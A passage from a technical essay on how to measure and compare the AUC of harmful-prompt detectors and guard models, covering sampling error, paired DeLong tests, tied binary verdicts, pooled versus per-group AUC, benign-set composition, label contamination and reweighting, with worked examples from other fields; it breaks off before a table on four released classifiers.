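Suppose one team reports an AUC of 0.980 and another, using its own 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, reports 0.985. The standard error of the difference is about √2 × 0.0101 = 0.014, nearly three times the gap. By Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, each detector would have to be tested on about 4,800 harmful and 4,800 benign prompts to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

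The 10,000 pairs give only a rough estimate because they overlap, with each prompt appearing in 100 of them. About 193 pairs with no prompts in common would give the same standard error, and only about four of those would be in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric confidence interval when the number in the wrong order is below five, because the estimates are then skewed towards 0.5. The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is therefore unreliable here.

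Some published tests are much smaller. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares hallucination detectors, which are meant to separate a language model's wrong answers from its right ones, on 200 trivia questions. The two small models answered only 5 and 12 of the questions correctly, and the 95% intervals for AUC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. No detector could be distinguished from those with the closest scores. Such ties also have causes other than small classes. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests similar detectors on seven benchmarks, the top detector's interval overlapped at least one other detector's on every benchmark.

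### Comparing detectors on the same prompts

Overlapping confidence intervals are weak evidence that two detectors perform equally well if both scored the same prompts. A sample with unusually hard benign prompts lowers both AUCs, and much of that shared error cancels in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) likens this cancellation to the paired t-test and uses the correlation between the two areas to reduce the standard error of their difference.

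The test in DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson's *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988) does this without assuming any shape for the score distributions. For each harmful prompt, the tester computes the share of benign prompts that it outscores under each detector and takes the difference, d. For each benign prompt, the tester computes the share of harmful prompts that outscore it under each detector and again takes the difference, e. Then

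variance of the AUC difference = var(d)/P + var(e)/N.

Dividing the AUC difference by the square root of this gives a z-score, which the tester compares with a normal distribution.

Suppose a second detector scores the nine prompts like the first, except that it correctly puts the disguised drug recipe above the data-breach question. Its AUC is 0.85, against 0.80 for the first. The change affects only two prompts, so d is 0.2 for the recipe, e is 0.25 for the data-breach question, and all the other differences are zero. The standard error of the AUC difference is 0.07. It would be 0.23 if the same results came from separate samples. The error is smaller with shared prompts because the Python question, which causes most of the error in each AUC, lowers both by the same amount. The gap of 0.05 is still less than one standard error, which is reasonable with nine prompts.

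Pairing helps more when the detectors are more similar. If two AUCs have equal standard errors and a correlation of ρ across samples, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − ρ)). In the earlier case of 0.980 against 0.985, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.014 to 0.0045. The gap would then be 1.1 standard errors, which is still too small to be convincing, but with 400 prompts of each kind it would be 2.2. Pairing therefore makes a realistic test set large enough, but 100 prompts of each kind are still too few unless the detectors agree almost completely.

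Some recent papers do test this way. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses DeLong's test to compare harmfulness scores on 774 safe and 2,671 harmful prompts. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests most of its methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on 1,953 examples. It tests two other methods on only 1,376 and leaves them out of its significance claims.

DeLong's test assumes that developers finalized both detectors beforehand and didn't train them on the test data. It also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten paraphrases of one bomb-making request carry less information than ten different requests, so a tester who treats them as independent will underestimate the error. Resampling whole groups of paraphrases avoids this.

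### One benign sample for every harmful prompt

In Rendle's sampled test, each test case gets its own random sample of negatives, so the errors are independent and the error in the average AUC shrinks as the number of cases grows. For an item ranked 100 out of 10,000, sampling 99 negatives gives an AUC with a standard deviation of 0.010. Averaging over five cases reduces this to 0.0044, consistent with the 0.004 that Rendle measured, and averaging over 5,000 users would reduce it to 0.00014.

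Detector tests usually compare every harmful prompt with the same benign sample. For example, *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tests its safety classifier on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. This gives 2.5 million pairs but only 1,716 draws from the benign population. As the number of harmful prompts grows, SE² in the standard-error formula approaches (Q₁ − θ²)/N, where N is the number of benign prompts. Reducing this remaining error requires more benign prompts.

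The size of that remainder depends on how the detector fails, which can't be determined from AUC alone. The detector might follow the exponential model above. Alternatively, 2% of benign prompts might outscore every harmful prompt, while the other 98% outscore none. The AUC is also 0.98 in this second case, but Q₁ is 0.98 and Q₂ equals θ², so SE² is exactly 0.0196/N.

| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Standard error, exponential scores | Standard error, 2% very hard benign prompts |
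|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0140 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0022 | 0.0140 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0014 |

In the last column, the measured AUC depends only on how many very hard benign prompts are in the sample, not on the harmful prompts, and 13% of samples of 100 would contain no very hard benign prompts and give an AUC of 1. In the exponential case, the harmful prompts matter most because a few of them score low and cause most of the errors.

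Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the two. The variance calculation behind DeLong's test, which also works for a single AUC, shows where a detector falls by splitting the variance into a harmful part and a benign part. In the nine-prompt example, the standard error is 0.17 and the benign part makes up 76% of the variance, mostly because of the Python question. A tester with that result should collect more benign prompts before looking for more harmful ones.

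### Detectors with few score levels

A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" creates many ties. If the nine-prompt detector reports only its decisions at the 0.70 threshold, 8 of the 20 pairs are in the right order, 2 are in the wrong order and 10 are tied. With half credit for ties, AUC is 0.65, as before. Without that credit, AUC is 0.40, which looks worse than guessing.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that the strict version always equals TPR × (1 − FPR) and that software packages differ in which version they report. For the same data, one Stata command gave 0.604 and another gave 0.364. Most programs give ties half credit. Muschelli considers even this potentially misleading because it connects the detector's single operating point to the corners of the plot with straight lines, which suggests a choice of thresholds that the user doesn't have.

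Hanley and McNeil's main example shows how much a coarse scale can lower AUC. A doctor rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area under a smooth curve fitted to the ratings is 0.911, and the area computed directly from the five ratings is 0.893. If the top two ratings count as yes and the rest as no, the area falls to 0.82. Each figure is an unbiased estimate of its own population value, so random sampling does not explain the drop. But when a yes-or-no detector is compared with a graded one, part of the difference in AUC comes from the number of score levels.

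The usual remedy, as with Llama Guard, is to compute a score from the probabilities behind the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of a "yes" token by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of this score. Ovalle and colleagues do the same for the models they compare with their own, and score Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately.

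These scores can still be nearly binary. Ovalle and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, give probabilities that cluster near 0 or 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured an extreme case, in which the losing verdict had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰. At about seven digits of precision, the winning probability rounds to exactly 1, so prompts with different scores become tied. The paper therefore uses log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), which keep the same order without creating these ties. A server may also return probabilities only for the most likely tokens. If the losing verdict isn't among them, its probability is unknown and the log-odds can't be computed.

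### Pooled and within-group AUC

A tester with prompts in several languages can compute one AUC over all the prompts, or compute one for each language and average them. Both estimates are unbiased under suitable random sampling, but they measure different things, so the detector that scores higher on one can score lower on the other.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of prompts in three languages, half of them harmful. Detector A gives these scores:

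| | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Spanish | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Thai | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Detector B gives every benign prompt 0.5. It gives 17 of every 24 harmful prompts 0.9 and the others 0.1, in all three languages.

Within each language, A has a perfect AUC of 1 and B has 17/24, or 0.71. When the tester pools the prompts, B still has 0.71, but A drops to 0.67. Harmful English prompts outscore only the benign English ones, harmful Spanish prompts outscore two of the three benign groups, and harmful Thai prompts outscore all three, so A correctly ranks six of the nine equally common kinds of pair. If the test had only two of the languages in equal numbers, A would beat B with a pooled AUC of 0.75. A would also beat B, with 0.83, if 80% of the prompts were English and 10% each were Spanish and Thai.

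This is a case of a theorem from Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi's *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026). For any number of groups, one detector can be perfect within every group and win on every mixture of fewer groups, and still lose when all of them are pooled equally. The reason is that pooled AUC includes pairs from different groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write it as

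pooled AUC = Σ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ, summed over all groups i and j.

AUCᵢⱼ compares the positives of group i with the negatives of group j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all positive-negative pairs that are of this kind. The formula also shows how pooling can hide a detector's poor performance within a group. In the paper's small example, the pooled AUC is 0.89, although the AUC within one of the two groups is only 0.5.

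Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers, using 11,019 answers from four question sets. In the half of the data they held out for confirmation, one method beat another on all four sets in 239 comparisons, and some mixture of the sets reversed the order in 66 of these (28%). However, they allowed any mixture, including unrealistic ones, and many of the reversals depended on how they defined a correct answer. They also compared four confidence scores for an image classifier and found no reversals in the 15 comparisons where one score won on all four families of image corruption. Nobody seems to have run the same check on harmful-prompt detectors.

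The right choice depends on how the operator uses the scores. If one threshold applies to all traffic, as in most deployments, pooled AUC is the relevant measure, and the mixture of groups should match the traffic. If the operator can set a threshold for each language, the within-language AUCs matter and A is clearly better. An operator could also convert each score to its percentile within its own group. When Movahhedrad and colleagues did this, all 66 reversals disappeared, but the conversion discards information if one group contains more harmful prompts than another.

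Papers should therefore state which AUC they report. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev, 2021) compared several software libraries on the same predictions from one recommender. Pooled AUC was 0.687. The average over users was 0.705 in two libraries and 0.858 in another. The library that gave 0.858 weighted users with more ratings more heavily and skipped users for whom AUC is undefined.

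## What happens to AUC when the benign prompts come from another source

Safety testers rarely have a random sample of the benign prompts that their detector will face. They take prompts from public datasets, write some themselves and add hard negatives, so the test mix differs from real traffic. The measured AUC is correct for traffic that resembles the test set, but two detectors can rank in the opposite order on real traffic.

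### AUC as an average over kinds of prompt

Keep the harmful prompts fixed and sort the benign ones into kinds, such as recipes, translations and security questions. Since AUC is the average column height under the ROC curve, averaging within each kind first, and then across kinds, gives

AUC = Σ vₖAₖ, summed over all kinds k.

Aₖ is the AUC when all the benign prompts are of kind k, and vₖ is that kind's share of the benign prompts. In the nine-prompt example, the detector has an AUC of 1 against the three easy prompts and 0.5 against the Python and data-breach questions. The easy prompts make up three fifths of the benign set, so the overall AUC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If questions like the Python and data-breach ones made up 2% of benign traffic, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.99.

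Because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, it is easy to conclude that the make-up of the test set doesn't matter. But AUC does depend on which benign prompts are in the set, and this can change the order of two detectors. Here are two invented ones:

| | Ordinary prompts only | Hard negatives only | Half hard negatives | 2% hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.848 | 0.989 |
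| Detector B | 0.970 | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.969 |

B wins the half-and-half test easily, but A is better on traffic with 2% hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives, A's lead is

0.025(1 − h) − 0.20h,

which reaches zero at h = 0.025/0.225, or 11.1%. A larger test doesn't help, because it only measures B's lead on the wrong mix more precisely.

Including many hard negatives is still useful because they show how a detector fails, and a random sample of 500 prompts would contain only about ten of them. An operator might also consider it worse to wrongly block a security researcher than someone who wants a recipe, and so could give hard negatives extra weight. The weights then reflect how much each error matters, and the result is no longer the AUC on the traffic.

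The difference in AUC between two detectors is the weighted average of their differences on each kind of benign prompt, so a detector that scores higher on every kind scores higher under any mix. If it scores lower on even one kind, a mix with enough of that kind reverses the order. Readers can therefore work out the result for their own traffic if testers publish AUC separately for each kind, provided the prompts within each kind stay similar. A detector could score higher on security questions as a whole but lower on those from professional penetration testers, who might be most of a particular product's users.

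### Measured reversals in networks

Network researchers have tested this directly on AUC. In link prediction, a method scores pairs of nodes, such as people or web pages, by how likely they are to be connected. The positives are real connections that the tester has hidden, and the negatives are unconnected pairs. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, a 2026 reassessment, kept the positives and the scoring methods fixed on eight networks and changed only the negatives. PA (preferential attachment) multiplies the two nodes' degrees, meaning their numbers of connections. RA looks at the neighbours that the two nodes share, and DR-RA adds a measure of each node's importance in the whole network. These are their average AUCs:

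| Method | All unconnected pairs | Uniform random sample | Sample with matched degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.7736 | 0.7725 | 0.5078 |
| RA | 0.9215 | 0.9218 | 0.8534 |
| DR-RA | 0.9257 | 0.9256 | 0.8419 |

The uniform sample gives almost the same AUCs as all the unconnected pairs, as the proofs predict. But when the negatives have degrees like those of the positives, PA falls to chance and RA beats DR-RA on all eight networks. DR-RA had been ahead on six of them, though its original lead was only 0.004.

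Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, explain why a node's degree, its number of connections, matters. A node with ten connections is ten times as likely to appear in a randomly chosen connection as a node with one. Positives therefore tend to involve better-connected nodes than randomly chosen unconnected pairs do. If degrees follow a log-normal distribution with spread σ, the paper's formula for PA's AUC simplifies to Φ(σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a spread of 1, PA has an AUC of 0.84 without any information about which nodes are connected to each other.

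With uniformly sampled negatives, preferential attachment (PA) had an average AUC of 0.83 across 90 networks and ranked 13th of 26 methods. With degree-matched negatives, its AUC fell to 0.54 and it ranked last. Among the graph neural networks, GCN rose from 14th to 2nd and GIN fell from 9th to 20th. The degree-matched ranking agreed better with a test in which each method recommended 50 connections per node. Uniform sampling correctly estimates the AUC over all unconnected pairs, but that AUC may be a poor guide to performance on the intended task.

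Negatives that are hard for one method can be easy for another. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs*, a 2026 paper, first used random negatives and two kinds that it labelled hard, one chosen by network structure and one by meaning. Preferential attachment (PA) did slightly better on the hard negatives, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.989, than on the random ones, where its AUC was 0.978. Its AUC fell to 0.550 only when the negatives were matched to the positives by degree. Hard negatives for safety classifiers could have the same problem. If experts pick benign prompts that contain alarming words, those prompts will mostly cause errors in detectors that rely on words.

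### How the sampler changes the best possible score

*Back to All-Entity Ranking* (Yu and Ha, 2026) derives the ranking that scores best on a test with a given negative sampler, where the task is to predict which item a user will choose next. If p₊ is the probability that an item is the true next choice and q is the probability that the tester draws it as a negative, the best ranking orders items by p₊/q. With uniform sampling, q is the same for every item, so the best ranking is the same as for the full catalogue. With any other sampler, a system can gain by giving lower scores to items that the tester draws often.

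In their LastFM listening data, 81.6% of the true next items were ones the user had already played, compared with 12.2% of the uniformly sampled items. A simple scorer that knows only whether the user has played an item should therefore add

logit(0.816) − logit(0.122) = 3.46

to the score of each familiar item, where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). If the tester instead draws all the negatives from the user's own history, every negative is familiar, and any unfamiliar item must be the right answer. The best weight is now negative and infinitely large, and the scorer that Yu and Ha trained reached −8.6.

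They also tested a full system, CRAFT-R, which counts how often the user has chosen each item before. They measured the mean of 1/rank, which is average precision with one hidden item. The same model scored 0.957 when the true item was familiar and the 20 negatives were not, but 0.059, close to the lowest possible value of 0.048, when the true item was new and the negatives were familiar.

The ratio rule also applies to AUC, since ranking prompts by how common they are among positives relative to negatives gives the highest possible AUC. Suppose words about hacking appear in 60% of harmful prompts, 1% of benign traffic, and 80% of a benign test set made of hard negatives. A detector that flags these words has an AUC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.01)/2 = 0.795 against the traffic and (1 + 0.60 − 0.80)/2 = 0.40 against the test set. It would do better against the test set if it treated the words as a sign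 that a prompt is benign. Tuning a detector on such a test set may therefore make it worse in use.

Recommender researchers have tried to make sampled negatives more realistic by drawing popular items more often. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* compared this with uniform sampling and with the full ranking, using four neural recommenders and recall at 10. The table gives Kendall's tau between each sampled order and the full order, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse:

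| Dataset | Uniform, 100 negatives | By popularity, 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Amazon Games | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Steam | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Popularity sampling did no better overall. It put BERT4Rec first on all five datasets, although BERT4Rec came last on two of them in the full ranking. The results hardly changed over 20 repetitions, so the random draw doesn't explain this. But with only four recommenders, swapping one pair changes tau by a third, so the differences between the two columns are rough. Recall at 10 also depends only on the top of the ranking, so the small sample distorts it whichever items the tester draws. The experiment can't separate that distortion from the effect of favouring popular items. The link-prediction results are better evidence for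 detectors because they use AUC and change only the negatives.

### Harmful prompts in the benign sample

A benign test set usually contains some harmful prompts that the labellers missed. The mixture formula treats them as one more kind of benign prompt. If they resemble the labelled harmful prompts, each group outscores the other half the time, so the AUC for this kind is 0.5. With a share β of mislabelled prompts,

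measured AUC = (1 − β) × true AUC + β × 0.5.

At 2% contamination, a true AUC of 0.99 becomes 0.980. Even a perfect detector gets only 0.99, so contamination can account for much of the remaining error of a very good detector. A tester who knows β can reverse the calculation:

true AUC = (measured AUC − β/2)/(1 − β).

Contamination of this type doesn't change the order of two detectors. It moves every AUC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and the gaps shrink by only 2% when β is 2%. The same holds if some benign prompts have also slipped into the harmful set. If a share α of the harmful set is really benign, and the mislabelled prompts on each side are typical of their true class, then

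measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The order stays the same as long as α + β is below 1. The corresponding result for training is that the classifier with the best AUC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUC on the clean ones, which *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) attributes to Menon and colleagues (2015).

The weak point is the assumption that the mislabelled prompts are typical. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) state this assumption explicitly in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They study tests in which some cases are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled, and they assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. The hidden positives then have the same distribution of ranks as the labelled ones, and β is enough to put upper and lower bounds on the ROC curve.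 The assumption fails if the choice of cases to label was biased. They also warn that treating every unlabelled case as negative can lead a tester to pick the wrong model.

Bias is likely for harmful prompts because labellers tend to miss disguised requests. Suppose 2% of a benign set consists of disguised harmful prompts. Detector C recognises them and scores them like other harmful prompts, so its AUC against them is 0.5. Detector D misses them, scoring them below the labelled harmful prompts 95% of the time. C has an AUC of 0.990 against the truly benign prompts, and D has 0.985. But the AUC measured over the whole benign set is 0.980 for C and 0.984 for D, so D scores higher because it misses the disguised prompts.

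Checking the labels of the highest-scoring "benign" prompts would uncover many of these errors. The tester should check the top-scoring prompts from every detector in the comparison, since correcting only the errors found using one detector's scores would favour that detector.

Contamination matters less when harmful prompts are rare. If a tester treats a random sample of traffic as benign and 0.1% of it is actually harmful, the AUC changes by at most 0.001, whatever scores those mislabelled prompts get. The sample also reflects the mix of benign prompts in that traffic, so it may give a better estimate of AUC than a carefully labelled set from another source.

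### When the harmful prompts change too

If a chatbot gains many Thai users, Thai prompts become more common among both harmful and benign prompts. Each group's share now enters AUC twice, once for the harmful prompt in a pair and once for the benign one. Let qᵢ be group i's share of all prompts, πᵢ the harmful fraction within the group and p the harmful fraction overall. In the formula for pooled AUC, Σ wᵢⱼAUCᵢⱼ, the weight for harmful prompts from group i and benign prompts from group j is

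wᵢⱼ = qᵢπᵢqⱼ(1 − πⱼ)/[p(1 − p)].

If every group has the same harmful fraction, this reduces to qᵢqⱼ, and AUC is a quadratic function of the shares. Movahhedrad and colleagues study what this does to comparisons. With two groups in shares q and 1 − q, the lead of one detector over another is

aq² + c(1 − q)² + 2bq(1 − q),

where a and c are its leads within the groups and b is its average lead on pairs that cross the groups. Winning in both groups isn't enough, because b can be negative. Some mix reverses the order whenever b is below −√(ac). For example, if a and c are both 0.02 and b is −0.05, the detector leads by 0.007 when the groups are split 90 to 10 but trails by 0.015 when they are equal. The order changes when the smaller group reaches 17%.

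The quadratic form also explains the three-language example, in which detector A is perfect within each language but its scores rise from English to Spanish to Thai. A random harmful prompt and a random benign prompt come from the same language with probability Σqᵢ², and A then orders them correctly. Otherwise A just follows the order of the languages and is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore

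½ + ½Σqᵢ².

With two languages in any proportion, Σqᵢ² is at least 1/2, so detector A's AUC is at least 0.75. With three languages in equal proportions, Σqᵢ² is 1/3 and detector A's AUC drops to 0.667, below detector B's constant 0.708.

No known method can quickly check every possible mix when there are many groups, but a grid gives a usable guarantee. The tester computes one detector's lead at every mix whose shares are multiples of 1/m, and takes the smallest lead, g. If b is now the largest lead within any single group, the lead on every possible mix is at least

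(mg − b)/(m − 1).

With four groups and steps of 1/40, there are 12,341 mixes to compute. If the smallest lead among these were 0.01 and the largest within-group lead were 0.10, the lead would be at least 0.0077 for every possible mix, including those between the steps. This guarantee covers changes in the mix, but not sampling error or changes within a group.

Reversals in real data seem to be simpler than the three-language case. Movahhedrad and colleagues could produce every reversal they found among methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers by mixing just two question sets. Of the 62 reversals they found in the first half of the data among methods that won on every question set, only 13 held up in the second half under both the original scoring of the answers and two alternatives. One of the more stable reversals was between the probability of the model's answer and a score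 for how well several sampled answers agreed. In the second half, answer probability won by 0.080 on an equal mix of the four sets and by at least 0.014 on each set, but lost by 0.079 on the least favourable mix. Moving about 17% of the weight between question sets was enough for it to fall behind by 0.01.

For image classifiers, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner across 15 types of image corruption. One of these reversed by at least 0.05, and three remained undecided. Reversals are therefore worth checking for, although most of the consistent winners seem to stay ahead.

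### Combined datasets with different rates of harm

Groups often differ in their fraction of harmful prompts, and the pooled AUC can then be higher than the AUC within any single group. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues found this in a breast cancer detection model (*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, 2023). They combined 11,593 American exams, of which 0.9% showed cancer, with 1,880 British exams, of which 31.4% did. They then changed the training, first by drawing equally from both countries and then by also removing exams that weren't part of routine screening.

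| Training | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Equal sampling from both countries | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Equal sampling, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The combined AUC ranks the three models in the opposite order to the AUC within either country. The original model had learned to give British exams higher scores, and 77% of the pairs in the combined test compare a British exam showing cancer with a healthy American exam. The model could order most of those pairs correctly by recognising the country.

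Tsue and colleagues simulated two datasets with an AUC of 0.7 each. One had 20% positives, and the other had 80% positives and much higher scores. The combined AUC was 0.85. The weights above give nearly the same answer for two sets of equal size whose scores don't overlap. In 64% of pairs, the positive comes from the high-scoring set and the negative from the low-scoring one, so the model always orders them correctly. In 4%, the sources are reversed, and the model always orders the pair incorrectly. The other 32% of pairs are within one set, so AUC = 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.86. If both sets had 20% positives, the same calculation would give 0.60, which is too low. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the set with higher scores also has a higher share of positives.

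Many safety tests take harmful prompts from collections of attacks and benign prompts from ordinary conversations. The two sources can differ in length, formatting and language, so a detector may separate the prompts partly by recognising their source. If all the harmful prompts come from one source and all the benign ones from another, there is no AUC within a single source to compare with, and nobody can tell from the test how much of the result comes from recognising harm.

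Tsue and colleagues recommend reporting each dataset separately or, if the model's scores differ little between datasets, giving each the same share of positives. They prefer separate results even when the difference in prevalence is real. This seems too strict for a detector that applies one threshold to all traffic, because if harmful prompts really are more common through one product than another, the detector can legitimately use that difference.

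### Reweighting and stratified sampling

A tester who knows the AUC on each kind of benign prompt and each kind's share of the traffic can use the mixture formula to calculate the AUC in deployment. For detectors A and B, the tester can reweight the results of the half-and-half test without collecting new prompts. With weights of 98% and 2%, A's AUC is 0.989 and B's is 0.969, which correctly ranks A higher.

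A rough estimate of the shares is often enough. A beats B as long as hard negatives make up less than 11.1% of benign traffic. If a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen benign prompts and finds four hard negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the share is roughly 0.5% to 5%. That whole range is below 11.1%, so A beats B on this traffic, apart from sampling error in the AUCs.

A tester who is still collecting prompts can choose how many of each kind to include. This is stratified sampling, and the variance that comes from the benign prompts is

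Σ vₖ²sₖ²/Nₖ,

where sₖ is the standard deviation of the column heights within kind k and Nₖ is the number of prompts of that kind. Suppose s is 0.03 for ordinary prompts and 0.30 for hard negatives, the traffic has 2% hard negatives, and detector A is tested on 1,000 benign prompts. A simple random sample gives a standard error of 0.0021. With 500 of each kind and the correct weights it is 0.0013. The best split makes each Nₖ proportional to vₖsₖ, which here means about 830 ordinary prompts and 170 hard negatives, and gives 0.0011. The even split is nearly as good and measures the AUC on hard negatives more accurately, so it is probably the better choice when the tester is unsure of the mix.

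Reweighting works less well when the test has few prompts of a kind common in deployment. If a kind makes up 30% of the traffic and the test has only ten examples of it, with a standard deviation of 0.30, that kind alone contributes a standard error of 0.028, which is larger than most differences between detectors that testers want to measure.

When prompts don't fall into clear kinds, a tester can instead weight each prompt by an estimated ratio, which is how common it is in deployment relative to the test. If the harmful prompts change as well, they need weights too. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, a 2022 paper on this type of correction, warns that the correction can perform poorly when the estimated ratios are wrong.

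In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) show that the measured fall in AUC depends on how the test set is adjusted. They used patients' earlier hospital notes to predict 13 findings on later X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. They then reweighted the test set so that the notes no longer helped to predict the finding. AUC fell for all 13 findings, but the fall was statistically significant for only six. In a second test, they kept almost all the positive X-rays and matched each with a negative X-ray from a patient whose notes suggested a similar risk. This time the fall was statistically significant for every finding, and AUC for a collapsed lung dropped from 0.879 to 0.722.

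Reweighting kept the overall mix of patients, while matching replaced most of the negatives with high-risk patients. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the model relied on signs of the patient's history or whether healthy X-rays from high-risk patients are harder to read. Similarly, if a harmful-prompt detector has a low AUC on hard negatives, it could mean that the detector relies on alarming words or that the prompts are difficult for any detector.

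Reweighting has a limit that no estimate of the ratios can fix. As Wang and colleagues state formally, every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the test. If the test contains no prompts in Thai, there is nothing to give more weight to. The missing prompts could have any AUC from 0 to 1, so if they make up a share u of benign traffic, the true AUC lies between

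(1 − u)Ā and (1 − u)Ā + u,

where Ā is the reweighted AUC on the kinds in the test. With u at 2%, detector A's 0.989 becomes a range from 0.969 to 0.989. A's lead of 0.0205 over B is certain to survive only if the missing kinds make up less than 2.0% of benign traffic. That is the worst case, in which A gets every pair with a missing prompt wrong and B gets every one right. An operator can estimate u by checking how much of a traffic sample fits none of the kinds in the test, but this covers only the prompts that people already send.

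## How detector AUC varies across published benign test sets

Researchers studying toxic-comment classifiers ran into this problem years before guard models existed. A classifier trained on online comments can learn that "gay" often appears in abuse, and then give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that contain it. These errors barely lower the AUC over all the comments because few of them contain the word.

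In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit proposed pinned AUC to expose bias associated with particular terms. As *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes it, the tester takes comments that contain a given term, adds an equal-sized sample from the full test set, and computes one AUC over the combination. The term with the lowest pinned AUC has the most bias.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, pointed out that the result also depends on how many of the comments in each group are toxic. The original test set was synthetic and had the same toxic share in every group, but real data rarely does. The formula for pooled AUC shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a classifier scores comments with a certain term too high, and the term is rare in the full test set:

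| Toxic comments | Harmless comments | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| with the term | with the term | 0.95 |
| without | without | 0.95 |
| with the term | without | 0.99 |
| without | with the term | 0.75 |

The same classifier gets a different pinned AUC depending on what share of comments is toxic with and without the term. If the share is the same in both groups, each row makes up a quarter of the pairs, and pinned AUC is 0.91. If half the comments with the term are toxic but only 10% of the others are, the last row shrinks to 6% of the pairs and pinned AUC rises to 0.96, which hides most of the bias. If those two shares are swapped, pinned AUC falls to 0.85.

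A 2019 follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposes reporting the parts separately. One of them, BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative), is the last row of the table. It compares toxic comments from outside the subgroup with harmless comments from inside it, so it doesn't depend on how common toxic comments are inside or outside the subgroup. Testing a harmful-prompt detector against one benign dataset at a time is the same kind of measurement, and each result is a term in the mixture formula.

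### Hard negatives that were easier

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested detectors with two benign datasets. The first was a set of 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the second was XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench (370), HarmBench (200) and JailbreakBench (100).

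The main detector was a probe that uses a simple weighted sum. Llorente-Saguer fitted it on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts that were not in the test, separately for each of 12 small models. These are the average AUCs:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

AUC was higher against XSTest than against Alpaca in all 36 combinations of model and harmful collection. XSTest should have been the harder set, especially because the probe's training data included Alpaca prompts but nothing from XSTest.

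But XSTest was harder than Alpaca for another probe on one of the same models, a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. That probe scores a prompt by the angle between its activations and a learned direction. Its AUC on HarmBench fell from 0.880 with Alpaca as the negatives to 0.743 with XSTest. The AUC of the weighted sum, computed from the same layer, rose from 0.954 to 0.968. As in link prediction, which negatives are hard depends on the detector, so a tester can't identify them by reading the prompts.

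The choice of benign set also changes how the 12 weighted-sum probes rank. On HarmBench, 15 of the 66 pairs of probes change order between Alpaca and XSTest. Most of the gaps are small. For example, the probe on the instruction-tuned Llama model leads the one on the instruction-tuned Gemma model by 0.020 against Alpaca and trails it by 0.008 against XSTest. With the XSTest sample sizes used here, an AUC near 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.007, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

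### Two released classifiers that change places

Llorente-Saguer also ran four publicly available classifiers on the same prompts. WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models with seven to nine billion parameters. Latent Guard is a probe. The first two columns of results use all the harmful and all the benign prompts, and the last two use HarmBench only:

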